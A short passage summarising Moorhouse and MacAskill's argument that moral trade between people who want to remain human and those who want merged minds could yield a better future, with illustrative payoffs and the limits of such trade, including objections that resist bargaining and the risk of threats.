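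Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is the more likely route to a very good future. Suppose the people who want to stay human care mainly about the Earth, so that controlling it is worth 90 to them and the rest of the solar system is worth 10. Those who want vast merged minds mostly need energy and space, so the Earth is worth 20 to them and the rest is worth 80. If the two groups share everything equally, each gets 50. If the first group takes the Earth and the second takes the rest, they get 90 and 80.

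The trade works because neither group minds what the other does with its share. Someone who thinks every complete merger kills people wouldn't accept a million mergers near Jupiter in return for a peaceful Earth, just as an opponent of slavery wouldn't accept it on another continent in return for a ban at home. Bargaining can also encourage threats, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think could cancel out the gains from trade or leave things worse than before. Once a group knew how much its neighbours hated forced mergers, it could take prisoners and threaten to merge them unless the neighbours paid.
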